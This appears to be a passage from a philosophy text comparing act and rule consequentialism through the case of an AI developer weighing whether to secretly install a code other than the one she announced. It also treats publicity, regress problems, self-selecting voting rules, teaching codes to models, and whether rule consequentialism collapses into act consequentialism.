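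Users would have trouble catching the developer, though her own staff would be more likely to. L and M choose the same act in 990 decisions out of 1,000, so a user who watches 20 randomly chosen decisions has only about an 18 per cent chance of seeing one in which they differ, and might well take it for an ordinary mistake.

The loss from discovery might also exceed 200 units. Hooker stresses that the results of being caught breaking the rules are typically so bad that even a low probability of it makes the breach not worth the risk. If the scandal made people distrust other companies' assistants as well, for a total loss of 1,000 units, the deception would be worth trying only if *p* was below 5 per cent. The larger loss makes deception rarer, but an act consequentialist still has to approve of it when *p* is low enough.

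A rule consequentialist asks what would happen if developers generally accepted a rule allowing them to install a code other than the one they announced whenever they expected more good to come of it. Users who knew that developers accepted this rule would no longer believe that an assistant had L just because somebody announced it. They would withhold information from every assistant, which would put everyone in the bottom row of the table. Even a developer who had intended to be honest would then do better to install M, which yields 850 units there, than L, which yields 800. A rule requiring developers to install what they announce keeps the outcome at 1,000. Because that is 150 units higher, the secret installation is wrong even if nobody would ever have discovered it.

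Rawls used a similar argument about punishment. E. F. Carritt had objected that if a cruel crime became common and nobody could catch the criminals, a utilitarian would have to hang an innocent man, as long as everyone thought him guilty. Rawls replied that somebody must have the authority to decide this, and that we should describe the institution that gives them that authority. He called this institution "telishment". Under it, high officials may frame an innocent person when they think it best for society, but only during a wave of similar offences.

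If telishment were a standing arrangement, it is hard to see who would keep the officials in check. People would not know whether a convicted man had been punished or telished, and they would worry about being telished themselves. Rawls concluded that telishment would almost certainly fail the utilitarian test. Giving developers authority to swap codes in secret would put users in a similar position, though with far less at stake.

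A defender of secret installation might propose a narrower rule that allows it only in rare and favourable cases. Suppose a fraction *f* of announcements are false. The deceptions gain an average of 50*f* units per assistant. But if users withhold information in proportion to their suspicion, the average loss is 200*f*, so the rule does more harm than good however small *f* is. If people instead ignored a risk of deception as low as one in a thousand, the best rule might permit deception at that rate. The rule consequentialist would then have to argue that deception is hard to keep so rare when each developer judges for herself whether her case qualifies.

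Alternatively, developers could keep the permission secret among themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions versions of rule consequentialism in which the rules can be relative to small groups. If only developers had to accept the designers' rules, users might never learn what the rules permitted, and every assistant could yield 1,050 units. To exclude this, rule consequentialists need a publicity condition, which says that moral rules must be suitable for everyone to know and acknowledge. In *Publicity in morality* (2010), Hooker says his own theory includes one. The idea is now most often associated with Rawls, who traced it to Kant.

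### Can secrecy make an act right?

The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick rejected any such condition. He says that it may be right to do in comparative secrecy "what it would be wrong to do in the face of the world" (quoted in Leslie Allan's *John Rawls*, 2020). De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend him in *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), the Polish translation of their 2010 paper. In one of their examples, a soldier admits to desertion, which carries a life sentence, and begs for mercy because he has two small children. Only one or two trusted people know what he did. The general gives him duties away from the front, orders those who know to keep quiet and has the records destroyed. The army would fight less well if other soldiers knew that fathers could desert without punishment. Because they won't find out, de Lazari-Radek and Singer think the general may be doing the right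 thing.

The developer who secretly installs M can reason as he does. She can say that her act produces a better result than honesty would, and that it doesn't cause the harm that a general practice would. One reply is that moral rules must be public. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that whether an act can be right only because it stays secret is a moral question, which must be settled by argument and not by definition. They agree that a person who acts in secret must be willing to let others do the same in relevantly similar circumstances. But one of those circumstances is that the act stays secret, so she needn't imagine a world in which everyone knows about it.

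Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, offers an argument that starts from blame and doesn't depend on defining morality as public. De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede that nobody should be blamed for following the best decision procedure. They also hold that someone who rightly breaks a useful rule in secret but is discovered may deserve a hostile public reaction, because otherwise people would stop taking the rule seriously. Smart held a similar view about a case Allan describes, in which a Frenchman living in England during the war can secretly use more gas and electricity than the government permits without doing harm, because nearly everyone else is complying. Smart thought the man ought to do it, but should also agree to be condemned and punished if caught.

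On this view, if users discover that the assistant has M, they should condemn the developer for doing what she ought to have done. Hooker finds this very hard to accept. We ordinarily think indignation is appropriate because someone did wrong, not simply because it gets results. If wrongness and blame are as closely connected as they seem, and public rules determine who deserves blame, then the same rules should determine which acts are wrong.

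De Lazari-Radek and Singer respond by equating a wrong act with one that the agent has decisive reason to avoid, which needn't have anything to do with blame. Hooker replies that someone who prefers strawberry sorbet to toffee, and whose choice affects nobody else, has decisive reason not to choose toffee, but choosing it wouldn't be morally wrong. The example shows that the two ideas differ, but not that wrongness always goes with blame, so an act consequentialist who is used to separating wrongness from blame may be unpersuaded. For most other people, it is a serious problem that the theory would have them denounce the developer and also hope that the next one does the same.

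De Lazari-Radek and Singer also argue that Hooker can't exclude secrecy altogether, since he allows people to break rules to prevent disaster. They imagine an army whose soldiers are too foolish to judge when resistance is hopeless, so the only safe rule for them is never to retreat without orders. One soldier, a genius, sees correctly that his position is lost and escapes. A television crew asks him why he left. If he explains his reasons, other soldiers will start to judge for themselves and the country will fall to a ruthless neighbour. Hooker's rule about disasters seems to require him to lie. De Lazari-Radek and Singer add that Hooker counts even one person's death as a possible disaster, so they expect the two theories to differ very little in practice.

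They are right that the publicity condition can't ban all secret acts. But a rule permitting secrecy to prevent disaster can itself be public. A developer can announce in advance that she may conceal an emergency change for a few days, and users can trust her other announcements almost as much as before. She can't announce that she will conceal M whenever that does slightly more good, because the concealment would no longer work once users expected it. So Hooker's theory still forbids installing M secretly, since doing so prevents no disaster.

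Whether or not the genius lies, he raises a further difficulty for Hooker. It seems odd that one brilliant person should have to follow simple rules designed for a million people who can't understand anything better. Hooker admits that a single code for everyone is less compelling in a world like that, and says that rule utilitarians have been concerned with people of roughly similar intelligence. A developer can't easily claim to be the genius in relation to her users. She knows far more about the assistant than they do, but her advantage is mainly information, which she could share with them. She isn't less biased than they are, and her calculation that the switch will do more good is the sort of judgement that designers' rules are meant to constrain.

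### How much openness do act consequentialists want?

De Lazari-Radek and Singer don't recommend secrecy as a general policy, because they think a shared public code creates trust and people who make decisions in private lose the benefit of criticism. Colonial administrators who debated how to govern only among themselves tended to conclude that whatever suited the empire was best for everyone. Elites of all kinds have found it easy to justify their privileges. A developer and her colleagues deciding in private what users should believe would face the same temptation.

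Another of their reasons applies even to a deception that nobody discovers. Some utilitarians think that a person's life goes worse when her preferences are unsatisfied, whether or not she knows. Most users would prefer a developer not to lie to them about how their assistant works. If frustrating that preference lowers total value by more than 50 units, the deception yields less than 1,000 even when *p* is zero. Sidgwick couldn't use this argument, because he thought that only conscious experiences have ultimate value.

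Sidgwick drew the stranger conclusion that the doctrine permitting secrecy should itself be kept fairly secret. The table shows why a developer might agree. If users know that she is an act consequentialist and unlikely to be caught, they can work out that she will install M whatever she announces. They will then withhold information, and she can achieve at most 850 units. To reach 1,000 or more, she must conceal both the code and the theory she acts on.

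She could take a more honest approach and remove her own incentive to deceive. Suppose she lets outside inspectors examine the installed system, and they would catch a switch half the time. The expected value of secretly installing M falls to 950 units, so installing L is now her best option. Users who know about the inspections have reason to believe her announcement, and she gets 1,000 units instead of 850. A rule consequentialist would probably add such inspections to the designers' rules, but he would also forbid the switch when the inspectors were likely to miss it.

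## Does judging the choice by rules start an endless regress?

If a developer's choice of code has to follow the designers' rules, the demand for further rules may never end. This worry has three versions. The first is about justification, or what makes the designers' rules the right ones. The second is about deliberation, because a developer who must first decide how to decide might never choose a code. The third is about teaching, because people can follow the designers' rules only if somebody has taught them, and somebody must have taught the teachers.

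### What justifies the designers' rules?

The critic argues that installing code L is right only if the designers' rules permit it. But selecting the designers' rules is also an act, so it is right only if some further rules permit it. Selecting those further rules is an act too, so the justification for installing L is never complete.

The ideal code is the one that ranks above the others, so it is a mistake to treat its selection as an act. A code can have the highest expected value before anyone writes it down, just as Everest was the highest mountain before anyone measured it. The ranking depends on the available evidence, but not on anyone choosing a code. So the justification has two steps. The designers' rules permit the developer to install L, and those rules belong to the code with the highest expected value.

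If someone announces that she has discovered the ideal code, or starts teaching it, she is acting, so the ideal code's rules apply to what she does. The ideal code stays the same even if she is mistaken about which code it is.

The designers' rules don't need a separate ranking either. Rule consequentialists rank whole codes, including the rules for designers and for the people who train them. In an earlier example, a rule requiring every developer to test her systems saved 50 units per system and used 20, a net gain of 30. Suppose 60 per cent of developers internalize this rule if their instructors only lecture about it. If instructors work through past failures with them, 90 per cent do, but the extra effort uses 5 units per system. A code with the testing rule but no special rule for instructors is worth 0.6 × 30, or 18 units per system. A code that also requires instructors to work through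 past failures is worth 0.9 × 30 − 5, or 22. This one comparison justifies both rules, which have to be judged together because the instructors' rule would be worthless if developers had no reason to test.

The regress might start again if two codes tied for first place, because somebody would then have to pick one. Hooker avoids this choice in his Stanford Encyclopedia entry by letting the tied code closest to conventional morality determine which acts are wrong. His reason is that moral change often has unexpected effects, most of which seem bad. This tiebreaker is less help with AI, since there is not much conventional morality about how to design a code.

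The critic can still ask why codes should be ranked by their consequences at all. Answering that requires an argument for the theory, which a further code wouldn't supply. Act consequentialists have to argue for their theory too. Hooker argues that rule consequentialism does better than its rivals at impartially justifying moral rules that people already find plausible. Many philosophers disagree, but their disagreement doesn't lead to a regress of codes.

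### Can the ideal code forbid its own installation?

The ideal code's rules about installing codes apply to every code, including the ideal code itself. They might forbid someone to install it.

In an invented country, everybody accepts an old moral code that is worth 1,000 units a year. The highest-ranked code, the ideal code, would be worth 1,200 if people generally accepted it. It includes a consent clause: nobody may install a moral code in a community unless most of the members agree. Without this clause the ideal code would be worth only 1,100, because officials would keep imposing codes that suited them. The education minister could install the ideal code by having every school teach it, but most people are attached to the old code and would refuse consent. The ideal code therefore forbids her to install it, and the country forgoes 200 units a year.

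A code could do the most good if people accepted it, and installing it now could still be wrong. These claims would conflict only if people had a duty to install whichever code ranks highest. Hooker denies that rule consequentialism contains an overriding commitment to maximise the good, from which such a duty might seem to follow. The ideal code could include a rule requiring people to spread it. That rule would conflict with the consent clause, and the code would need to specify which takes priority, as it must when keeping a promise conflicts with helping a friend.

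The result is still awkward, because a rule consequentialist has to tell the country that it would be wrong to make everyone better off in this way. It is less awkward given that the consent clause allows the minister to argue for the new code in public and hold a vote. If the old code were leading to a famine, the rule about preventing disaster would override the clause.

If a rule consequentialist exempted the ideal code from its own consent clause, every reformer would believe that the exemption covered the code she favoured. The exemption would also gain nothing in the ranking, which assumes that people already accept the code. Where everyone accepts the new code, nobody needs permission to introduce it, so the exemption would be one more thing to learn, with no benefit. This is a real weakness of ranking codes by what they would achieve once accepted, because the ranking doesn't account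 for how people could come to accept them. Hooker assumes acceptance by about 90 per cent of people, which leaves room for rules about dealing with the other 10 per cent, but not for rules about a world in which hardly anyone accepts the code yet.

A developer could face the same difficulty. Suppose the designers' rules forbid her to install any code that independent inspectors haven't examined, and no such inspectors exist. Taken literally, the rule forbids her to install any code, including L. She needs a temporary rule to follow until inspectors exist, and a ranking that assumes general acceptance won't provide one.

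### Voting rules that choose themselves

A code can permit its own installation without recommending it. Suppose an agent with M has to choose a code for the assistant in our example. M requires it to do what is impartially best, so by M's own standard M is the wrong choice, and the agent will choose L, which yields 150 units more. If a user asked an assistant with L to choose a code for his next assistant, it would presumably choose L, because L favours the user.

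Economists have studied the same property in voting rules. Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, calls a voting rule self-selective if a society that used it to choose among voting rules would choose the rule itself. Applying this test requires knowing how people would vote on voting rules. Koray and Slinko (2006), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, assume that voters care only about outcomes, so each voter prefers whichever rule would produce the outcome she likes better.

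In one of their examples, three voters rank five options. Two rank them *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, and the third ranks them *e*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. The Borda count gives an option 4 points for each first place, 3 for each second place, and so on down to 0. Option *b* wins with 9 points, and *a* gets 8. If the first voter were a dictator, *a* would win. Suppose the voters use the Borda count to choose between the Borda count and this dictatorship. The first two prefer *a* to *b*, so they vote for the dictatorship, which wins two votes to one.

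Koray proved that this problem is very general. His theorem covers voting rules that treat all options alike and choose any option that everyone ranks first. Among these, only dictatorships choose themselves in every situation and against every possible set of rivals. But Koray and Slinko point out that a society might reasonably refuse to consider inefficient rules, which sometimes choose an option when everybody would prefer another. They show that when all the rivals are efficient, some rules that aren't dictatorships also choose themselves.

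The theorem doesn't undermine the ideal code. The difficulty in Koray's setting comes from combining several voters' conflicting preferences, whereas a consequentialist ranks all codes on a single scale of value. The ideal code also doesn't have to choose itself to be the standard of right and wrong.

Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, propose a weaker requirement. They call a voting rule self-stable if no rival could get enough votes under that rule to replace it. In their model, a group will vote on a change, and the voting rule sets how many votes the change needs. The members don't yet know how they will vote, but they know how likely each of them is to want the change. A member who is more likely than the others to want it generally prefers a rule that requires fewer votes.

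Even self-stability can be impossible. In one of their examples, three of five voters prefer a threshold of two votes, one prefers three, and one prefers four. If the threshold is three, the first three voters have enough votes to lower it to two. If it is two, the other two voters have enough votes to raise it to three. Four isn't stable either, because four voters want to lower it. Thresholds of one and five are also unstable, because everyone wants to raise the first and lower the second.

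The remedy is a separate rule for amendments. Barbera and Jackson prove that every group has a self-stable constitution of this kind. Majority rule for ordinary business, with unanimity for changing the voting rule, always works. In the group of five, the voter whose favourite threshold is three will never agree to change majority rule. Barbera and Jackson avoid a regress of rules for changing rules by letting the amendment rule govern changes to itself as well, so two levels are enough.

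They also describe a constitution with the opposite fault. California used to require a two-thirds majority for school bonds, but a simple majority of voters could change that requirement. In 2000 they lowered it to 55 per cent, with only 53.4 per cent in favour. A developer's strict rule against changing her system's code without notice would be just as fragile if her board could repeal it by an ordinary vote. The designers' rules should therefore cover how she may change her company's rules. But stability doesn't show that a rule is good, and Barbera and Jackson say they aren't trying to identify the best constitutions. A bad code can last a long time if the people who benefit from it can block every amendment.

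### Deciding how to decide

Even if the designers' rules are justified, the developer still has to decide what to install. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that users will withhold information from an assistant with M. M's expected value is 1,050 − 60, or 990 units, and L's is 1,000, so she should install L if she has to decide now. But she could first run a study to find out how users would react. She would then have to decide which study to run, and before that, perhaps, how to compare studies. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, points out that every decision is made in some way, and that choosing the way is a further decision. In daily life people stop at some point, and the problem is to explain why stopping is rational. Smith (1991), in *Deciding How to Decide*, asks whether there is a regress problem at all.

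An act-consequentialist developer choosing between the same two codes faces the same problem as a rule-consequentialist one, because she can waste just as much time choosing how to compare them. The regress arises in her decision procedure, since using a criterion of rightness takes effort and she has to decide how much effort to spend. Neither theory's criterion produces a regress. Act consequentialists judge her decision to stop thinking by its consequences, and rule consequentialists judge it by the ideal code.

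Lin argues that the developer may stop once further thought about how to decide is no longer obviously better than acting. Suppose a study would reveal for certain how users will react, with a 70 per cent chance of leading her to install M, for 1,050 units, and a 30 per cent chance of leading her to install L, for 1,000. The average is 1,035 units. If running the study reduces the total by 10 units, it is worth 1,025, which is clearly better than the 1,000 from installing L at once.

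She could also commission a review of research methods to look for a cheaper study. No method can be worth more than 1,035 units, so the review can't be worthwhile if it costs more than 10. If it costs 4 and might turn up a study that costs 5 instead of 10, it would gain at most 1 unit. Going up another level is no longer obviously better, so she can run the study and choose a code.

Economists run into the same regress when they try to describe people who find it hard to work out what is best. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives the example of someone who can take either $100 or an amount that depends on a 500-digit number. If the number is prime he gets nothing, and otherwise he gets $200. He can see the number, so in one sense he has all the information he needs, but he can't tell whether it is prime. If he thinks the chances are even, both options look equally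 good. Finding out would be worth $50 to him, because he would then get $200 half the time and $100 the other half.

But now he has more options. He can try to test the number with a calculator or buy a book of algorithms, though he may not know whether either will help. Every new way to reduce his uncertainty brings more uncertainty. If an economist assumes that he picks the best method, she seems to credit him with the ability he was supposed to lack.

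Lipman's solution is to look for a complete list of options. The list starts with the two payments, followed by every way of finding out more about them, then every way of finding out more about those methods, and so on. It is complete when it contains every way of reducing the uncertainty about the things on it. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, because another round of additions would leave the list unchanged. The person then takes the option that looks best to him.

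An ordinary infinite series of steps may not complete the list. A plan that uses one method from the first round, one from the second, and so on through all the rounds isn't on the list after any particular round, because it always needs methods from later ones. So Lipman continues the construction beyond all the finite rounds, using transfinite steps. He proves that the construction eventually reaches a fixed point, provided there is some limit on how much a single computation can reveal.

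The person in the example doesn't have to go through any of this. The economist constructs the list to describe that person's choice consistently. If the developer's list consists of installing L, installing M, running the study and commissioning the review, and she knows what each involves, the list may already be complete. Lipman's result means that we can coherently say she chose the best available method as she saw it. It doesn't mean that she saw her options accurately, and Lipman allows that people's perceptions can be badly wrong.

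She might also be unsure which moral theory is true. If she gives rule consequentialism a 60 per cent chance of being right and act consequentialism 40 per cent, she could act on the likelier theory or give each some weight. Each option is a second-order norm, which tells people how to act when they are uncertain about morality. If she is uncertain about those norms too, she seems to need third-order norms. In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney argues that if every norm applied only to people who believed it, someone with doubts at every level could never make a rational choice. Since that is hard to accept, he concludes that at least one norm must apply to people whatever they believe. He thinks it is the enkratic principle, which says roughly that you should act on your best judgement about what you ought to do.

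Suppose the developer weighs both theories and concludes that, all things considered, she ought not to install M secretly. On Tarsney's view, it is then rational for her to be honest, and she needn't prove that she weighed the theories correctly. His principle is about rationality, so it doesn't settle which moral theory is correct. A developer who reached the opposite conclusion just as carefully would also be rational to act on it.

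Doubts at every level can also shrink until they no longer matter. Suppose one theory gives an option a score of 10 and another gives it 0. The developer is considering two ways of combining them. One weights the theories at 70 and 30 per cent, which gives 7, and the other reverses the weights, which gives 3. If she combines those scores in the same two ways, she gets 5.8 and 4.2, and repeating this brings both as close to 5 as she likes. The calculation works because she averages at every level and the gap shrinks by the same proportion each time. It also requires a common scale, which would be hard to find here because the act consequentialist measures the secret installation by the good it produces, while the rule consequentialist says that it is forbidden.

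A rule can spare the developer some of this effort. The designers' rules might require a particular test and allow her to stop deliberating after it, and the ranking of codes would take into account the downsides of deliberating too long or too little. An act consequentialist could adopt the same stopping rule as a decision procedure. If one more day's thought would have been worth the delay, the two theories would differ on whether she was right to stop, as they did on the employee's honest answer to her boss.

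### Who taught the teachers?

Rules are no use until people learn them, and when Hooker ranks codes he counts only the burden of teaching them to new generations. At the end of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, he reports an objection from John Andrews, Robert Ehman and Andrew Moore. New generations need teachers. If the teachers already hold the ideal code, how did they come to hold it? If they don't, the conflict between the ideal code and their own will create burdens.

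The conflict matters because Hooker starts with new generations so that sexist or racist beliefs won't influence the ideal code merely because people already hold them. He also wants the same code to be best for both Michigan and Mississippi in the 1960s. But a teacher who believes that women should obey men will probably teach equality badly. If that counts against teaching equality, it counts more heavily in places where more teachers are sexist. The beliefs that Hooker meant to exclude would then affect the ranking.

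He could assume that the teachers already hold the code. The ranking compares imaginary societies, so we can imagine one in which each generation learned the code from the one before, and we needn't ask how the code began. This avoids the regress but doesn't explain how an actual society could come to have the code, which is the same difficulty the education minister faced.

A society doesn't need a first generation of perfect teachers, just as English didn't need a first generation of perfect speakers. Paulson (2024), in *Internalizing rules*, describes internalising a rule as gradually taking over the teacher's job. A child first follows an adult's instructions, then gives herself the same instructions aloud, then silently, and finally responds correctly without them. Paulson thinks this process also explains how people can revise moral codes little by little from one generation to the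 next. Parents who are only half convinced that women are equal to men may raise children who are more convinced and can teach it better. So the chain of teachers needn't go back for ever. But the intermediate generations do bear burdens, and rule consequentialists still have to say whether those burdens count.

The rule consequentialist Dale Miller (2020) argues in *Moral Education and Rule Consequentialism* that a code should count as generally adopted when it is generally taught, rather than when people generally obey or accept it. On this view, the ideal code is the one it would be best to teach everyone, given that some people will learn it badly or not at all.

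This can change which code is ideal. Suppose a simple code is worth 10 units for each person who accepts it, and a more demanding one is worth 12. If we assume 90 out of 100 people accept whichever code we are considering, the demanding code is better, by 1,080 units to 900. But if teachers put the same effort into each, and 95 people learn the simple code while only 60 learn the demanding one, the simple code is better, by 950 to 720. Hooker would also subtract the burden of raising acceptance of the demanding code to 90 per cent, which might reverse his ranking. The teaching version doesn't require him to choose a percentage.

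Timothy Miller also defends this approach in *From Compliance, to Acceptance, to Teaching* (2021). Rule consequentialists moved from compliance to acceptance because accepting a rule can have effects besides obedience, such as reassuring other people. Miller argues that the advantages they claimed for acceptance really favour teaching. He also thinks they should pay more attention to where in the theory they place their assumptions.

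The objection about teachers is a good case for that advice. If the theory starts from teaching, it needn't assume that anybody already accepts the ideal code, so it needn't explain how the first teachers acquired it. People can teach rules they don't fully accept, but how well they do so depends on what they believe, so a theorist predicting the results of teaching a code has to make some assumption about the teachers' beliefs. Tobia's *Rule-Consequentialism’s Assumptions* makes the wider point that selecting an ideal code requires assumptions about who will accept the rules and how people will teach and enforce them.

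*Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness* (Sauchelli 2025) describes Tim Mulgan's theory as ranking moral outlooks by the expected value of trying to teach them to the next generation, setting aside the costs of changing existing moral beliefs. If the beliefs set aside include the teachers' own, Mulgan is idealising the teachers, much as Hooker could. Otherwise, the teachers' beliefs affect his ranking. So a theory based on teaching deals with the second half of the objection no better than one based on acceptance, and it has to count or exclude the same costs.

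### When the pupil is a machine

A developer can train a system to follow a code that she doesn't hold herself. She may think that strangers deserve as much help as users and still train an assistant to follow L. A child notices when his parents tell him to be honest and then lie to the neighbours, but an assistant learns from its training material and needn't have seen how the developer behaves. So it matters less here how the first teacher came to hold the code, because she only has to understand it and be willing to teach it.

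The developer's beliefs, and those of her staff, can still keep the assistant from learning L. Suppose people grade 1,000 of the assistant's decisions during training, and L and M differ in ten of them. Graders who think the needier stranger should get the appointment will mark L's choice as a mistake in exactly those ten cases. The assistant may then learn something between L and M. To prevent this, the developer can write L down, train the graders to apply it whether or not they agree, and check their marks on the ten cases. All of this costs money, as Andrews, Ehman and Moore would lead one to expect.

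Hooker also imagines teaching children who haven't yet learned any moral code, but a language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, much of it full of moral opinions, before the developer starts to teach it L. If some of those opinions conflict with L, she will have to train the model out of them. Hooker ignores the difficulty of replacing existing moral beliefs because he thinks unjustified beliefs shouldn't shape the ideal code for people. The developer can't ignore that difficulty for the same reason, because she is estimating what L will achieve in an actual machine.

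The developer also has to find out whether the machine has learned to follow the code or only to recite it. Paulson cites research on two- and three-year-olds who repeat an adult's instructions during a task but don't follow them. A model might likewise describe L perfectly and then favour the stranger. The developer should ask it what L requires and also test what it does in cases where L and M differ.

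If the developer later uses this assistant to help train its successor, the assistant may introduce errors into the moral code it passes on. Suppose each model passes on 98 per cent of the code correctly, and all later models inherit each new error. After ten generations, only about 82 per cent of the original code is left. Unlike a family that passes on its morals by word of mouth, the developer can compare every new model with the original text and correct errors before they accumulate. This works only as well as her tests do, and the people who run them have to understand the code.

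The regress about teachers remains for the developers themselves. The first people to write moral codes for AI systems had no older generation of developers to teach them the designers' rules. Hooker ties wrongness closely to blame, and it seems unfair to blame someone for breaking a rule that nobody taught her and that she couldn't have worked out. He would have to say that an early developer who broke an untaught rule either could have worked it out or did nothing wrong. A developer who released an untested assistant could hardly claim that she couldn't have worked out the rule, because the reasons for testing are easy to see. That would be a better excuse for breaking a complicated rule, such as one about how one model may train another.

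## Do the two levels collapse into one?

Rule consequentialism is a distinct theory only if it sometimes requires an act that does not have the best consequences. Since the 1960s critics have argued that it never does, because any good reason for breaking a rule is also a reason for rewriting it.

This argument applies both to the assistant's code and to the rules its designers follow. The code might gain exceptions until L had turned into M. If nothing else changed, the assistant would calculate, but its developer might still have to follow rules in choosing and installing its code. The designers' rules might also shrink to a single instruction to install whichever code will do the most good. Rule consequentialists would then judge the developer exactly as act consequentialists do.

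### How a rule turns into "do what is best"

David Lyons gave the best-known version of the argument in 1965, and Smart summarises it in *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams 1973). Suppose there is a rule to do R, but making an exception in circumstances C would have better consequences. Then "do R except in C" is a better rule. Any reason for an act utilitarian to break the rule is also a reason for a rule utilitarian to amend it. After enough amendments, the two theories require the same acts in every case, even if they give different reasons. Philosophers call such theories extensionally equivalent.

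This treatment seems not to work for some acts, because they are harmless when a few people do them and harmful when many do. *On the extensional equivalence of simple and general utilitarianism* (Feldman, 1997) describes a test that some utilitarians hoped would set their theory apart. Applying the test means considering what would happen if people generally did acts relevantly like the one in question. For example, a lawn might withstand forty crossings a day. Each person who crosses saves a unit of time, but the forty-first ruins the grass, at a loss of 200 units. If all hundred people who pass by crossed, the total would be 100 − 200, or −100. The test therefore seems to forbid even the first person to cross, although her crossing does only good.

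Lyons's answer depends on which acts count as relevantly alike. Crossing after ten people is a different kind of act from crossing after forty, because the consequences differ. If people cross only when fewer than forty others have, forty people save a unit each and the grass survives. The test now permits the first crossing and forbids the forty-first, just as act utilitarianism does.

Smart goes further than Lyons. He argues that no list of exceptions can cover every situation in advance, so the only rule sure to match act utilitarianism is the act-utilitarian rule itself, "maximize probable benefit". On his view, an adequate rule utilitarianism would contain only that rule.

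L and M choose differently in ten decisions out of 1,000. The developer could add an exception to L for each of the ten. Each exception would let the assistant give the appointment to the needier stranger, for a gain of 5 units. With all ten, L would require the same acts as M in all 1,000 decisions. Smart would presumably tell the developer to drop the list and install M, which can also deal with cases she didn't foresee. If nothing else changed, the total would be 1,050 units.

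### Why the exceptions stop

Other things do change, because agents have to learn the rule and other people have to live with it. Hooker considers both in his ranking.

He first uses this to answer Smart's one-rule version. He argues in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* that someone who internalised only "maximise the good" would be disposed to try to follow it on every occasion. The rule would then be her decision procedure, and hardly any consequentialist recommends using it that way. Driver (2002), reviewing Hooker's main book on the theory, *Ideal Code, Real World*, quotes his prediction that people would eventually realise that everyone had just this one rule, and that trust would then break down.

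Hooker gives three reasons why the best rules don't keep gaining exceptions. The first is that exceptions make a code harder to learn, which is why Code A beats Code B by *n* − 1 to *n* − 2 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration. We can think of B as A with more exceptions, which do 5 units of good once people have learned them but add 6 units to the burden of teaching. The second is temptation, since every exception to the rule against stealing gives a person who wants something another chance to convince himself that the exception applies. The third is lost assurance, since people who know that their neighbours' rule against stealing has dozens of exceptions will worry about their property.

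These reasons don't rule out every exception. An exception belongs in the code if it does more good than is lost through teaching, misuse and distrust. Suppose that in three of the ten cases the stranger is in severe pain, and the developer adds a clear exception for severe pain. The exception gains 15 units. It loses only 6, because most users understand it and expect to benefit from it one day, so they withhold little information. The amended code yields 1,009 units, which is 9 more than L. If exceptions for the other seven cases would gain 35 units but lose 194, the developer should leave them out. The assistant will then still favour its user in seven cases where a different act would do more good, so its code hasn't collapsed into M.

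### Can a machine learn all the exceptions?

Hooker wrote his reply with children in mind, but a machine may learn complicated rules much more easily than a child can. If so, Code B could beat Code A, and so could a code with many more exceptions than B.

A machine could also learn exact limits that people can't. In *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, Woollard (2022) discusses Leonard Kahn's example of a demon who will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should obviously lie. Woollard takes Kahn to think that if we reduced the number of Londoners one at a time, or had John break a more serious rule, an exact number would mark the point where breaking the rule becomes wrong. She doubts that the ideal code would contain such numbers, because people would struggle to remember one for every rule and situation,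 and would have to believe that one victim more or less made an enormous moral difference.

But the people who use the model would still have the second difficulty, because they would be relying on an assistant whose behaviour changed completely at a point that made no sense to them. Woollard's other example is a moral code that treats pain as less important on Tuesdays, which people would find hard to accept without an explanation of what is special about Tuesdays. A machine could learn that rule too, but few users would trust it.

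Learning a code easily is also different from learning it exactly. Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, imagines a nautical almanack that gives a ship's position correctly in 99 per cent of cases and a long calculation that always does. A navigator who had done the calculation and was sure of it would be foolish to steer by the almanack when the two disagreed. But if he was likely to have made a mistake, he might do better to trust the almanack.

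L selects the best act in 990 decisions out of 1,000, the same record as the almanack. M does better only if the assistant can identify the other ten. Suppose the assistant also sees a needier stranger where there isn't one in 1 per cent of the 990 decisions, and loses 5 units each time. It then loses 49.5 units on average, which cancels almost the whole gain of 50, even if no user ever reacts.

OpenAI has admitted that its models don't yet fully reflect its October Model Spec, so a developer should expect some errors and try to measure them. She should test cases where an exception almost applies but doesn't. If the model gets 1 per cent of these wrong, she needs about 300 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. Exceptions can also conflict, and a code with ten exceptions has 45 pairs to check. A long code may therefore be easy to train into a model and still take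 a lot of work to check.

Temptation doesn't disappear either. The assistant has no property or career to protect, but the people who want something from it have interests of their own. If being in severe pain gets a stranger the last appointment, some strangers will lie about their pain, and each further exception gives them something else to lie about.

The point about lost assurance applies to machines as much as to people. If *T* is the value lost because users withhold information, M yields 1,050 − *T*. M beats L if *T* is below 50, but beats the code with three exceptions only if *T* is below 41.

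The size of *T* will depend on the product. People who ask an assistant to book train tickets may have little to hide from it, while people who ask it about their health or their marriage have a lot to hide. The developer can also reduce *T*. She might build a version of M that never uses what a user has said in confidence to decide against that user, which would make it a rule-bound machine again, at least about confidences. If this change reduced the gain from 50 units to 30 and the loss from 200 to 10, the assistant would yield 1,020 units, more than any of the other codes that users know about.

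So Hooker's reply to the first collapse depends on facts that can differ from one machine to another. M may be the best code for some products. A rule consequentialist can accept this, and it doesn't follow that people should calculate the same way.

But he has to keep the machines from affecting the ranking of codes for people. *Rule-Consequentialism and Irrelevant Others* (2009) shows how they might, with the example of a distant planet, Zargon, that has ten times as many people as Earth. Zargonians learn moral codes from preprogrammed microchips, at a tenth of what it takes to teach someone on Earth. For Earth alone, the less demanding of two codes scores higher, at 1,500 to 1,000, because teaching the other uses up nearly all the good it does. If the ranking includes both planets, the more demanding code scores higher, at 173,000 to 21,000. People on Earth would then have to make greater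 sacrifices because of strangers they could never affect.

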